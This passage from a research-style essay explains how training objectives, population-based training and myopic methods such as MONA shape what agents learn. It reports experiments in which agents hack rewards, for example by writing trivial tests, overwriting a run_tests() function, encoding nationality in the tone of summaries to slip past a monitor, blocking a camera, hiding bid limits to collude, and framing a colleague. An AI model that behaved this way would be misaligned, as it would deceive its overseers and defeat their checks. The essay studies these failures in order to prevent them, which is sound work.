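*Agent Incentives* notes that the causal relationships often follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective. This supports assumptions about a reward function, which the designer wrote, more than assumptions about pedestrians, whose behavior the designer does not control.

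### Ties

Under the altered score with the position held at "path", taking the long way scores 1. Barging and then taking the long way also scores 0 + 1 = 1. With no discounting and no penalty per step, the two plans tie, so an optimal policy can still barge. The randomly erring agent of Farquhar and colleagues sometimes barges by accident, and it still averages 1 on the altered score, the same as an agent that never barges.

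If every first move leads to the same return, REINFORCE's average update is zero, for the same reason that the button's bonus cancelled out under decoupled approval. A policy that starts out pushing half the time is therefore under no systematic pressure to stop.

An agent that breaks the tie by tossing a coin will push the person into the river half the time. Its next decision is then the same as if the person had fallen in by accident, so it takes the short way and gets the ice cream while it is still cold. The altered score was meant to prevent this outcome.

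Discounting breaks this tie because it penalizes any wasted step. At γ = 0.99, pushing first scores 0.99 and the long way scores 1. A penalty of k per step also breaks the tie, with scores of 1 − 2k and 1 − k. Both work only because the push takes an extra step. If the agent could push the person while setting off on the long way, the plans would tie at any discount factor.

A direct penalty for pushing would work even then, and it could be tiny. Under the ordinary score, a push gains the agent 9, so the penalty has to exceed 9. Under the altered score, a push gains nothing, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough. The designer still has to recognise a push but no longer has to work out how bad it is.

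Sometimes every optimal policy causes the harm, so there is no tie between harmful and harmless policies to break. Suppose the agent can also sprint along the riverbank, which earns a reward of 2 but knocks the person into the water. With the person's position held at "path", sprinting still earns 2, so every optimal policy sprints. There is still no control incentive, because the harm is a side effect.

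Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability: actions not aimed at the protected variable are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand influences from many directions. They also say that stability seems hard to prove. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but no number of harmless examples can prove that it is stable.

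### Falling short of the optimum

Even when discounting makes the long way the only optimum, training may stop somewhere near it. Let p be the probability that a policy pushes whenever it finds the person on the path, and suppose it otherwise takes the long way. With the position held at "path", its altered score J satisfies

J = (1 − p) + pγJ, so J = (1 − p) / (1 − γp)

| Probability of pushing, p | Score without discounting | Score at γ = 0.99 | Real episodes that include a push |
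|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.999 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.990 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.917 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

(The last row drops to zero because, in the altered calculation, a policy that always pushes keeps finding the person back on the path and never sets off.)

At γ = 0.99, a policy that pushes someone into the river in half of its episodes scores within 1% of the best possible score. An engineer looking only at the score could think training was finished. The difference between pushing and not pushing was about 9 under the ordinary score, but it is only 0.01 for a single push under the altered score. In a larger environment, ordinary noise in the returns could hide a difference that small for a long time. Meeting a low threshold for the disposition is therefore much harder than reaching a good score.

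Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive because the network is too small, there is too little data or the training run is unlucky.

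When training is imperfect, an agent's behaviour may not match the incentives in its score. An agent trained on the ordinary score may never discover that pushing raises it, and its good behaviour may not survive a longer training run or a larger network. An agent trained on the altered score may start with a habit of pushing and keep it, because dropping the habit would raise its score by only a hundredth of a point.

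## When the training procedure rewards what the objective does not

Even if the designer of the barging world has drawn the diagram correctly, broken the ties with a small penalty and trained for long enough, we can infer the policy from the objective only if training selects solely by the written objective. In practice, an algorithm adjusts the weights, a second process may tune the algorithm's settings or drop weak runs, and an engineer picks a model to keep. All three affect which network results, but the written objective may govern only the weight adjustments.

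### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed, meaning that the behaviour it favours would improve performance but the learner would not pick it up even with enough capacity and training.

Machine learning researchers routinely hide incentives. A classifier would do better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, but researchers keep the test data out of training, so the classifier can't act on that incentive. Similarly, a recommender scored on accuracy would do better if its least predictable users left, but an algorithm that never receives information about how its recommendations change the audience can't learn to drive those users away.

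Path-specific scoring removes the incentive from the score, whereas hiding leaves the score alone and relies on some feature of the learning algorithm to keep the incentive hidden. If an engineer changes that feature for an unrelated reason, such as faster training, the change may reveal the incentive even though the score is the same.

In a complicated system, a learner may fail to pursue an incentive even when it is revealed, so it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

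### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In one of the unit tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so cooperating is worthwhile only at a discount factor above 1/2. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

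The learner in this test has a discount factor of 0, so it should always defect. It counts only its current reward and has nothing to gain from changing its environment for later benefit. The designers want it to defect, since cooperation would be a sign that this protection had failed.

The basic learner is a single number, trained by REINFORCE, that sets the probability of defecting. It almost always learned to defect, and so passed the test.

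Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners in parallel and repeats three steps at regular intervals:

1. Rank the learners by performance, here the reward on the last step of the interval.
2. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their settings.
3. Randomly vary everyone's settings.

Population-based training was meant to tune the learning rate in this experiment, but it also copies weights, so it selects directly among policies. With large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward table and the discount factor of 0 had not changed.

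The arithmetic shows how. A learner that cooperates with probability p on every step expects a reward of

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

If p is the probability of cooperating, the p term in the reward comes from having cooperated last time, and the −p/2 term is the reward lost by cooperating now. With a discount of 0, REINFORCE credits an action only with its effect on the current reward, so it responds only to the −p/2 term and lowers p. The ranking uses the whole reward, which rises with p, so copying favours the cooperators.

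### Two ways for the future to leak in

Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, and they ran a control experiment for each.

One explanation for the cooperation is that the outer process works on a longer timescale than the learner. If it ranks the learners after ten steps, the reward on the tenth step depends on what each learner did on the ninth. An experiment isolated this effect by replacing the copying with a second round of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared when the interval was longer than one step and not otherwise.

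Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. Policies change slowly, so a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and is now receiving the benefit. Ranking by current reward therefore favours cooperators, even though cooperating lowers that reward.

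They begin an example with five learners that all cooperate until one of them, A, switches to defecting. After every step, the best learner's policy replaces the worst learner's. With ties broken arbitrarily, the example continues like this:

| Step | A | B | The other three | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A's policy replaces B's |
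| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | B's policy replaces A's (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator's replaces A's |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator's replaces A's (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator's replaces B's |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator's replaces B's (no change) |
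| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | |

Defection spreads once and then dies out. Each defector benefits from its earlier cooperation for one step, but its own defection then hurts it on every later step until a copy of another agent replaces it.

The control for this mechanism used Q-learning, with no population or outer process. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again 0, and the agent acted at random 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so most of its experience of each action comes just after it took that same action.

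In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Its estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together because of the reward table. Whenever the estimate for defecting is higher, the agent starts to defect and earns 1/2 once, then −1/2 repeatedly, which lowers that estimate until the agent returns to cooperating.

In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed, and failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To produce these failures, the researchers had to start each agent with an invented memory of an unrewarding defection and in the state that follows cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it does not show that ordinary Q-learning often fails this way.

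The other unit test is a prediction task without reinforcement learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Plain gradient descent passed this test, and adding population-based training again led to failures.

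### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. That raises a rival's rank, so copying no longer favours cooperators.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. It also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The exception was a population of 10 learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

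The method changes which learner receives the consequences of an action, but leaves the reward and the discount factor unchanged. It works only while the copies of the environment stay similar enough for a learner to move between them.

### Copying and the simulated users

The recommender simulation applies the same outer process to a setting where users can change. Krueger and colleagues trained a small network by gradient descent to predict which of 10 article types each of 10 user types would choose. The gradient contains no term for making users more predictable. They compared 20 such networks trained independently with 20 trained using population-based training, which replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

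Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The mix typically ended up as a single user type after a few hundred steps. Some change was certain in this simulation even without copying.

More accurate networks might change users more regardless of how they were trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. The networks under population-based training changed their users more than the independent ones did above 60% accuracy, but less below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that copying reveals. If so, a test on a weak model could miss a problem that appears as the model improves.

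Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation 100 times with different random seeds. They kept population-based training but changed the score it used to choose which networks to copy, so the correction went to the part of the procedure that carried the incentive. They tried three substitutes for users' actual interests:

- the interests users had at the start;
- the interests they would have developed under random recommendations;
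- the interests given by a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, and random recommendations worked marginally best. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. User loyalty changed as much as before, as intended.

The simulated users' interests still drifted somewhat, as they do even under random recommendations, because these users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shifts their interests faster than a random one because it keeps showing them the same topics. Path-specific scoring stopped training from selecting for recommenders that change users' interests, but accurate recommendations still changed them as a side effect.

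Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping had no significant effect on the drift in this simulation under population-based training. In the rerun, it slowed learning at first, and therefore the drift, but later improved accuracy and ended with more drift. Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons why it doesn't remove the incentive. Learners return to the same copy of the environment after a full rotation, so they can still benefit from what they did there. The copies also diverge, so another learner's users become a poor stand-in for what a learner's own users would have been like without its influence.

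### Random rewards in language models

Population-based training is a visible addition to a training run, but a more recent case involves a standard part of the algorithms that train language models to reason.

*Spurious Rewards* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers during training raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. A random reward favours no answer over any other, so the average REINFORCE update is zero. If only the written objective mattered, random rewards should have produced no systematic improvement.

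The paper's explanation is clipping, which keeps each update small by removing any further gain from raising a token's probability beyond a set factor. If the factor is 1.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points before reaching the limit, but a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Over many random updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. One of this model's tendencies was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

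In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They derive a bound on the bias that clipping introduces and argue that the bias is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. On their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

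A third explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics benchmark. The survey treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

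Whichever explanation is right, behaviour can change even when the reward is uninformative. This matters for the ties in the barging world, where REINFORCE alone exerts no systematic pressure for or against pushing. If the returns are noisy and clipping makes policies less varied, as Chen and colleagues argue, a policy that starts out pushing in 80% of episodes could drift towards pushing in all of them.

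### Training each step on its own

In the experiments described so far, unintended selection defeated short-sighted training. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), from a Google DeepMind team that Farquhar also led, provides evidence in the other direction. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with every reward that follows it. MONA instead chooses the action a in state s that maximises

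r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and the approval r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what happens after the action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

In the barging world without any approval, the long way scores 1 and the push scores 0, because the reward of 10 arrives a step later and doesn't count. The agent therefore takes the long way. This holds as long as the overseer sees no use in pushing people, even if they don't recognise that it is wrong. But if they work out that a clear path is worth 10 and approve the push on that basis, the push scores 10 and MONA trains the agent to push.

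Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper makes this precise using the instrumental control incentive. Let sᵢ be the state that the action at step i leads to, and T the last step. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all the states sᵢ, …, s_T and their rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on sᵢ and on the immediate reward and approval for that step.

The proof follows from the paths in the diagrams. In ordinary training, paths run from the action through sᵢ and later states to every later reward, and all those rewards count towards the agent's utility. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the utility for this decision, and no arrow runs from them or from later states to anything that does. That leaves two paths from the action through sᵢ, one to the immediate reward and one to the approval. Because of the second path, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about how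 useful the action is.

### Three environments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also affected the training of the first.

In the first environment, a programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A grader scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also shapes how the model writes them, so training favors easy tests.

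After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this. Asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It later switched to code that returned a fixed value. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher observed reward, but MONA produced better code, as judged by separate tests the agents never saw. Both kinds of agent had tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

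(The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer. Gemini had already learned to solve such problems well, and the team needed room for improvement. They acknowledge that this affects exploration in subtle ways.)

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, then uses only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. The team built the data so that the right decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeds their expenses predicts the right decision 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

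The ordinary agent exceeded 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. To check whether nationality was causing its decisions, the team swapped the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer counted as correct. An agent that ignores nationality would score the same as before, while one that relies on it entirely would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

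The summaries conveyed the information through their tone. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary described these figures as a very low ratio of debt to income when she was Welsh, and as leaving her very little to live on when she was English. The monitor looked for references to nationality and found none.

The swap tests the disposition better than the reward or the monitor does, because it changes the one variable in question and measures the effect. It also takes the agent slightly outside its training data, in which nationality and the right answer always went together.

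In one experiment in this environment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it and still hid it in the tone. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it explored.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. The team varied the training horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimise. Fully short-sighted training with approval produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the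 camera more likely. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisier, and to learn the task when there was no approval. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

The most telling experiment starts with an agent that already blocks the camera every time, so it tests whether removing the incentive can undo the behaviour as well as keep a learner from discovering it. MONA removed the behaviour in about as many training steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. The published curve shows the run with the highest observed reward out of three, a choice that would favour hacking if anything, and the other two runs looked similar.

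This is good evidence that changing the incentives can change the disposition, at least in the training environment. But the trick was worse than useless under this objective. The approval came from a policy that did the task properly, so detours to the camera scored worse than heading for the hole. The equivalent in the barging world is the altered score plus a penalty that breaks the tie.

The team also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could both gain by agreeing to keep prices low. The team expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as hiding their price limits in the digits of an opening bid, but never settled on one under either method. The team suspects problems with the training setup. Because ordinary training didn't produce sustained collusion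 despite the incentive, the environment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The forecasts in MONA take human effort, so a developer might prefer to generate them automatically. The developer could have a fixed copy of a model finish the episode after the agent's action, then use the resulting reward as the approval. The agent can't coordinate with its later self, because the fixed copy makes the later decisions and never learns.

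When the team tried this with the loan applications, the hack returned. The agent learned to write the summary in a tone that swayed the fixed model's decision, and swapping the nationality once again changed the outcome.

The agent has no effect on the fixed model's weights, but it affects the model's decisions because the model reads the summary. The diagram now has a path from the agent's action to the approval, through the summary, the fixed model's decision and the resulting reward. The theorem assumed that no such path existed. The path-specific objective similarly requires that the substituted values not depend on the agent's action.

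If a tone that sways an untrained reader is enough, ordinary training in the original experiment may have found a one-step trick rather than a coordinated plan. To check, the team gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a fixed model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the fixed model did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent did much better, which suggests that it had learned both to write the code and to read it.

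The team describes a range of ways to produce approval. At the cautious end, an overseer approves an action only if it would help with the overseer's own plan for finishing the task. At the other end, the overseer runs the whole episode in the real environment and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Its traders might notice the coded summary, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the approval, even if no one meant to endorse the code.

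### Replications and remaining gaps

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published results for neural-network agents in that environment. In the released data, agents hacked 91.5% of episodes and completed 7.7% as intended at the end of ordinary training, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. This confirms the published contrast but is not an independent replication, since Heath used the original team's files and didn't rerun the full training.

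Heath also replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

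MONA doesn't address hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and short-sighted training would reinforce this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in conversation, language models trained on one reply at a time learned to exploit the model that graded them, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. Training on whole conversations led to some of the same habits. For single-step hacks, the MONA team proposes making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but expects this to be difficult with very capable agents.

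The unit tests also suggest that selecting among trained agents can restore the incentive that MONA removes from training. Suppose a developer trains twenty MONA agents and releases the one that earned the most reward over whole episodes. If one of the twenty happened to block the camera, the developer would probably release that one.

The team states that MONA only removes the incentive to learn multi-step hacks and doesn't guarantee a policy free of them. Even perfect optimisation would not change this, because an action that sets up a hack may also earn an immediate reward. If pushing the person made them drop a coin worth 2, a short-sighted agent would push them for the coin, then find the path clear and take the ice cream. Based on a judgement about the real world rather than a proof, the team argues that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, and that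 good-looking but harmful long-term plans are hard to find by accident.

They also warn that a model may already have its own character when this training begins, as the researcher Richard Ngo had argued, and may pursue hacks that the training never encouraged.

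## Routes that were never open in training

Even when training selects only for the written objective, it does so only in the situations that arise during training. Besides altering the score, a designer can keep a policy from learning a route by closing that route during training, for instance by putting a railing between the agent and the person on the path, or by patching the bug that lets a coding model overwrite its own tests. The agent behind the railing never learns whether pushing people would increase its score, and the railing may be gone when the agent is in use.

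Changing the score leaves the route open, so the agent can at least try it in training and gain nothing. How much it learns from this depends on how often it tries.

### Why rare actions get little correction

A neural network usually computes a number for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), summing over all actions b

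Let Q(a) be the average return after action a in some state, and let V = Σ π(b)Q(b) be the policy's average return there. A small increase in z(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on V gives

∂V/∂z(a) = π(a)Q(a) − π(a) Σ π(b)Q(b) = π(a) [Q(a) − V]

The quantity in brackets is the action's advantage, or how much better the action does than the policy's average. REINFORCE follows this gradient on average, so the expected change in an action's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage.

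Take the barging world with the ordinary score and a penalty of 11 for barging. Barging and then taking the short way totals −1, and the long way totals 1. For a policy that chooses between these two plans, the numbers are:

| Probability of barging | Advantage of barging | Average pressure on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −1.8 | −0.18 |
| 1% | −1.98 | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | −1.998 | −0.002 |

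As barging becomes rarer, it falls further below the policy's average reward, so each instance receives close to the full correction. But there are fewer instances to correct, so the overall pressure against barging fades. Reducing its frequency from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly ten times as many updates as reducing it from 10% to 1%.

These are averages, and a particular run may contain no correction. An action with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never occurring in 1,000 tries.

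Many developers train language models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. In a group of 16, an answer with probability 0.001 is absent about 98% of the time. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports this happening at the opposite extreme, where models stopped updating once nearly every answer in a group was a hack.

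### States the agent never visits

The calculation above covers a single state. Over a whole environment, the pressure in each state also depends on how often the agent visits it, so there is no pressure in states it never visits. How the policy behaves in those states depends on how it stores its behaviour.

Suppose the policy is a table with separate logits for every state, and it starts out choosing among the three actions at random. A million episodes with a prize of 10 may make it perfect at that prize, but they don't change the entry for a prize of 100. The first time the sign reads 100, the agent pushes the person with probability one third.

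A network shares its weights across states, so its behaviour at a prize of 100 would change too, but the direction of the change can depend on incidental details. Suppose a very simple network computes the logit for pushing as b + wx, where x is the prize as the network receives it, and the other logits stay fixed. Training at an input x then changes the logit at another input y in proportion to 1 + xy.

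If the designer measures the prize in tens, the training prize of 10 becomes x = 1 and the large prize of 100 becomes y = 10. The logit changes by 2 units at the small prize and 11 at the large one, so training against pushing at a prize of 10 discourages it even more at 100. But designers often centre their inputs. If the prize is measured from a midpoint of 55, again in tens, the two inputs become −4.5 and 4.5, and the changes are 21.25 units at the small prize and −19.25 at the large one. The objective and the training episodes are the same as before, but every update that makes pushing less likely at a prize of 10 now makes it more likely at 100.

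Something similar happens in language models. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a program grades the answers and accepts some wrong ones. Sharing one model across prompts can suppress or amplify reward hacking, depending on the size of the training steps. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model, which is roughly what a table does, removes the effect.

### The coin at the end of the level

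*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives the best-known demonstration of good training behaviour generalising to the wrong goal. Its agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agent became good at getting there.

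The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. The agent still navigated competently to the end of the level, but often missed the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, since it was given only for getting the coin, but in the training levels going to the end earned the same reward.

A success rate alone doesn't clearly show whether an agent has learned the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps that got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent heading right will run into some coins on its way. This one did 3.63% better than a baseline, and that difference may come merely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

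A low success rate could also mean that the agent lacks the skill to handle unfamiliar levels. To check for this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour from levels where they don't. It then scores the policies on both goals, although the proxy played no part in training. The policies that failed at the true goal still pursued the proxy competently.

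With a railing in place, the barging world has the same flaw as the original CoinRun levels. The agent takes the long way round in every episode, whether it has learned to "leave people alone" or to "take the quickest way that is open". If somebody later removes the railing, an agent that has learned the second rule will barge through people because that route is now open and quicker.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of levels, and the agents misgeneralised less as the share grew. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. So training doesn't have to include every situation the policy will meet. It may be enough to include some in which the competing rules earn different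 returns. But the designer still has to think of the competing rule. Varying the person's position, for example, would not correct a policy that pushes only when the prize is 100.

### Closing a loophole and opening it again

Experiments on interventions against reward hacking directly test routes that were closed in training, usually as a control. Researchers train one model in an environment with a loophole and another in the same environment without it, then give both problems where the loophole is open.

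*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes three such environments, built for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems and earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if it compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real one, so the model can pass by writing tests that check nothing. The test problems use other names for the function, so a model that had only memorised the name would gain nothing. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained each model ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

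Wong and colleagues had presented an earlier version of this environment in 2025, with three runs per condition. Before any training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training with the loophole open, it hacked in about 79% of answers to the test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem properly but also overwrote the tests. The model trained without the loophole, whose prompts never mentioned an evaluation function, hacked about 0% of the time when the loophole was open.

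This result supports closing the loophole, but it doesn't show that clean training taught the model to leave the tests alone. With the loophole closed, a program gets the same reward whether or not it defines its own test function, so training doesn't systematically discourage defining one. The simplest explanation is that the behaviour was very rare at the start and nothing in clean training made it more common.

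Two other loopholes in the early version support this reading. In both, the prompt included some of the test cases, and the model could alter them. The untrained model and the model trained without these loopholes both sometimes exploited them, though the team ran each variation only once.

A rate of 0.09% was also high enough for training to reinforce the trick. At 256 answers per step, the model would try it about once every four steps, and with the loophole open, hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps. A model that passes the test after clean training may therefore fail it after a short training run with the loophole open.

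A model can also fail to learn a loophole that is open during training. In the 2026 version, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the easier ones, so it earned rewards for honest answers more often on the easier set. The models in the other 40% of runs on that set could have learned to hack but didn't, and their training prepared them for other circumstances no better than training without the loophole would have.

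Removing hacks from the training data is another way to close the route. In the early version, the team used perfect labels to discard every answer that hacked successfully before it could contribute to an update. Hacking still rose to 0.9%. Failed attempts and correct answers that also overwrote the tests remained in the data, and the team thinks hacking increased because these related habits grew. When they penalised hacks instead, the rate stayed at about 0%.

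In the medical environment, the model already tends to defer to patients before training. A patient describes a problem and adds a leading question, which suggests a wrong diagnosis half the time. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with the reference physician and half a point if it agrees only with the patient. Training with this reward made the model more deferential to patients' wrong suggestions. Here, too, closing the loophole prevented training from strengthening the habit. The best monitored models hacked 22 to 23 percentage points less than the unmonitored one, level with the model trained without the loophole.

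A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the route to get it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a way to check, using models trained on mathematics and code with and without loopholes. In one loophole, the prompt contains a hint that gives away the answer. The test replaces the hint with a wrong one, as the MONA team swapped the nationality on a loan application. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained with this loophole had learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong.

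Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with several known loopholes and, as a control, trained other copies on a version with all the loopholes patched. Models that learned to hack also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for instance by framing a colleague for misconduct, while the control models didn't. Patching therefore seems to prevent hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour. This result doesn't show whether the control models would hack if somebody removed the patches.

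### Bug fixing with protected tests

Clean training can change a model's existing habits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) reported a control with mixed results. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. One version, "assigned rules", gave no reason for the rules except that the constitution assigned them. Another, "value-grounded rules", justified them by appeal to American interests.

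The team then trained both models for 50 steps on SWE-smith, a set of bug-fixing tasks. The environment restored the tests and their settings before grading, so neither model could pass by editing them. The team called this standard coding RL and compared it with training in environments that rewarded hacking.

They measured hacking on three sets of problems. Two of them, Impossible-SWEbench and Impossible-LiveCodeBench, contain programming tasks with tests that contradict the task, so only a model that cheats can pass. The prompt tells the model to stop and report such tests. The third, School of Reward Hacks, has 1,073 mostly non-coding tasks whose prompts state a crude grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful".

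After standard coding RL, both models hacked less on Impossible-SWEbench than before. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the assigned-rules model's hacking rate stayed at 0.5%, far below its 52% after training that rewarded hacking. The value-grounded model's rate rose to 6.4%, still below its 13% after training that rewarded hacking. But on School of Reward Hacks, the assigned-rules model's rate rose from 23% to 30%.

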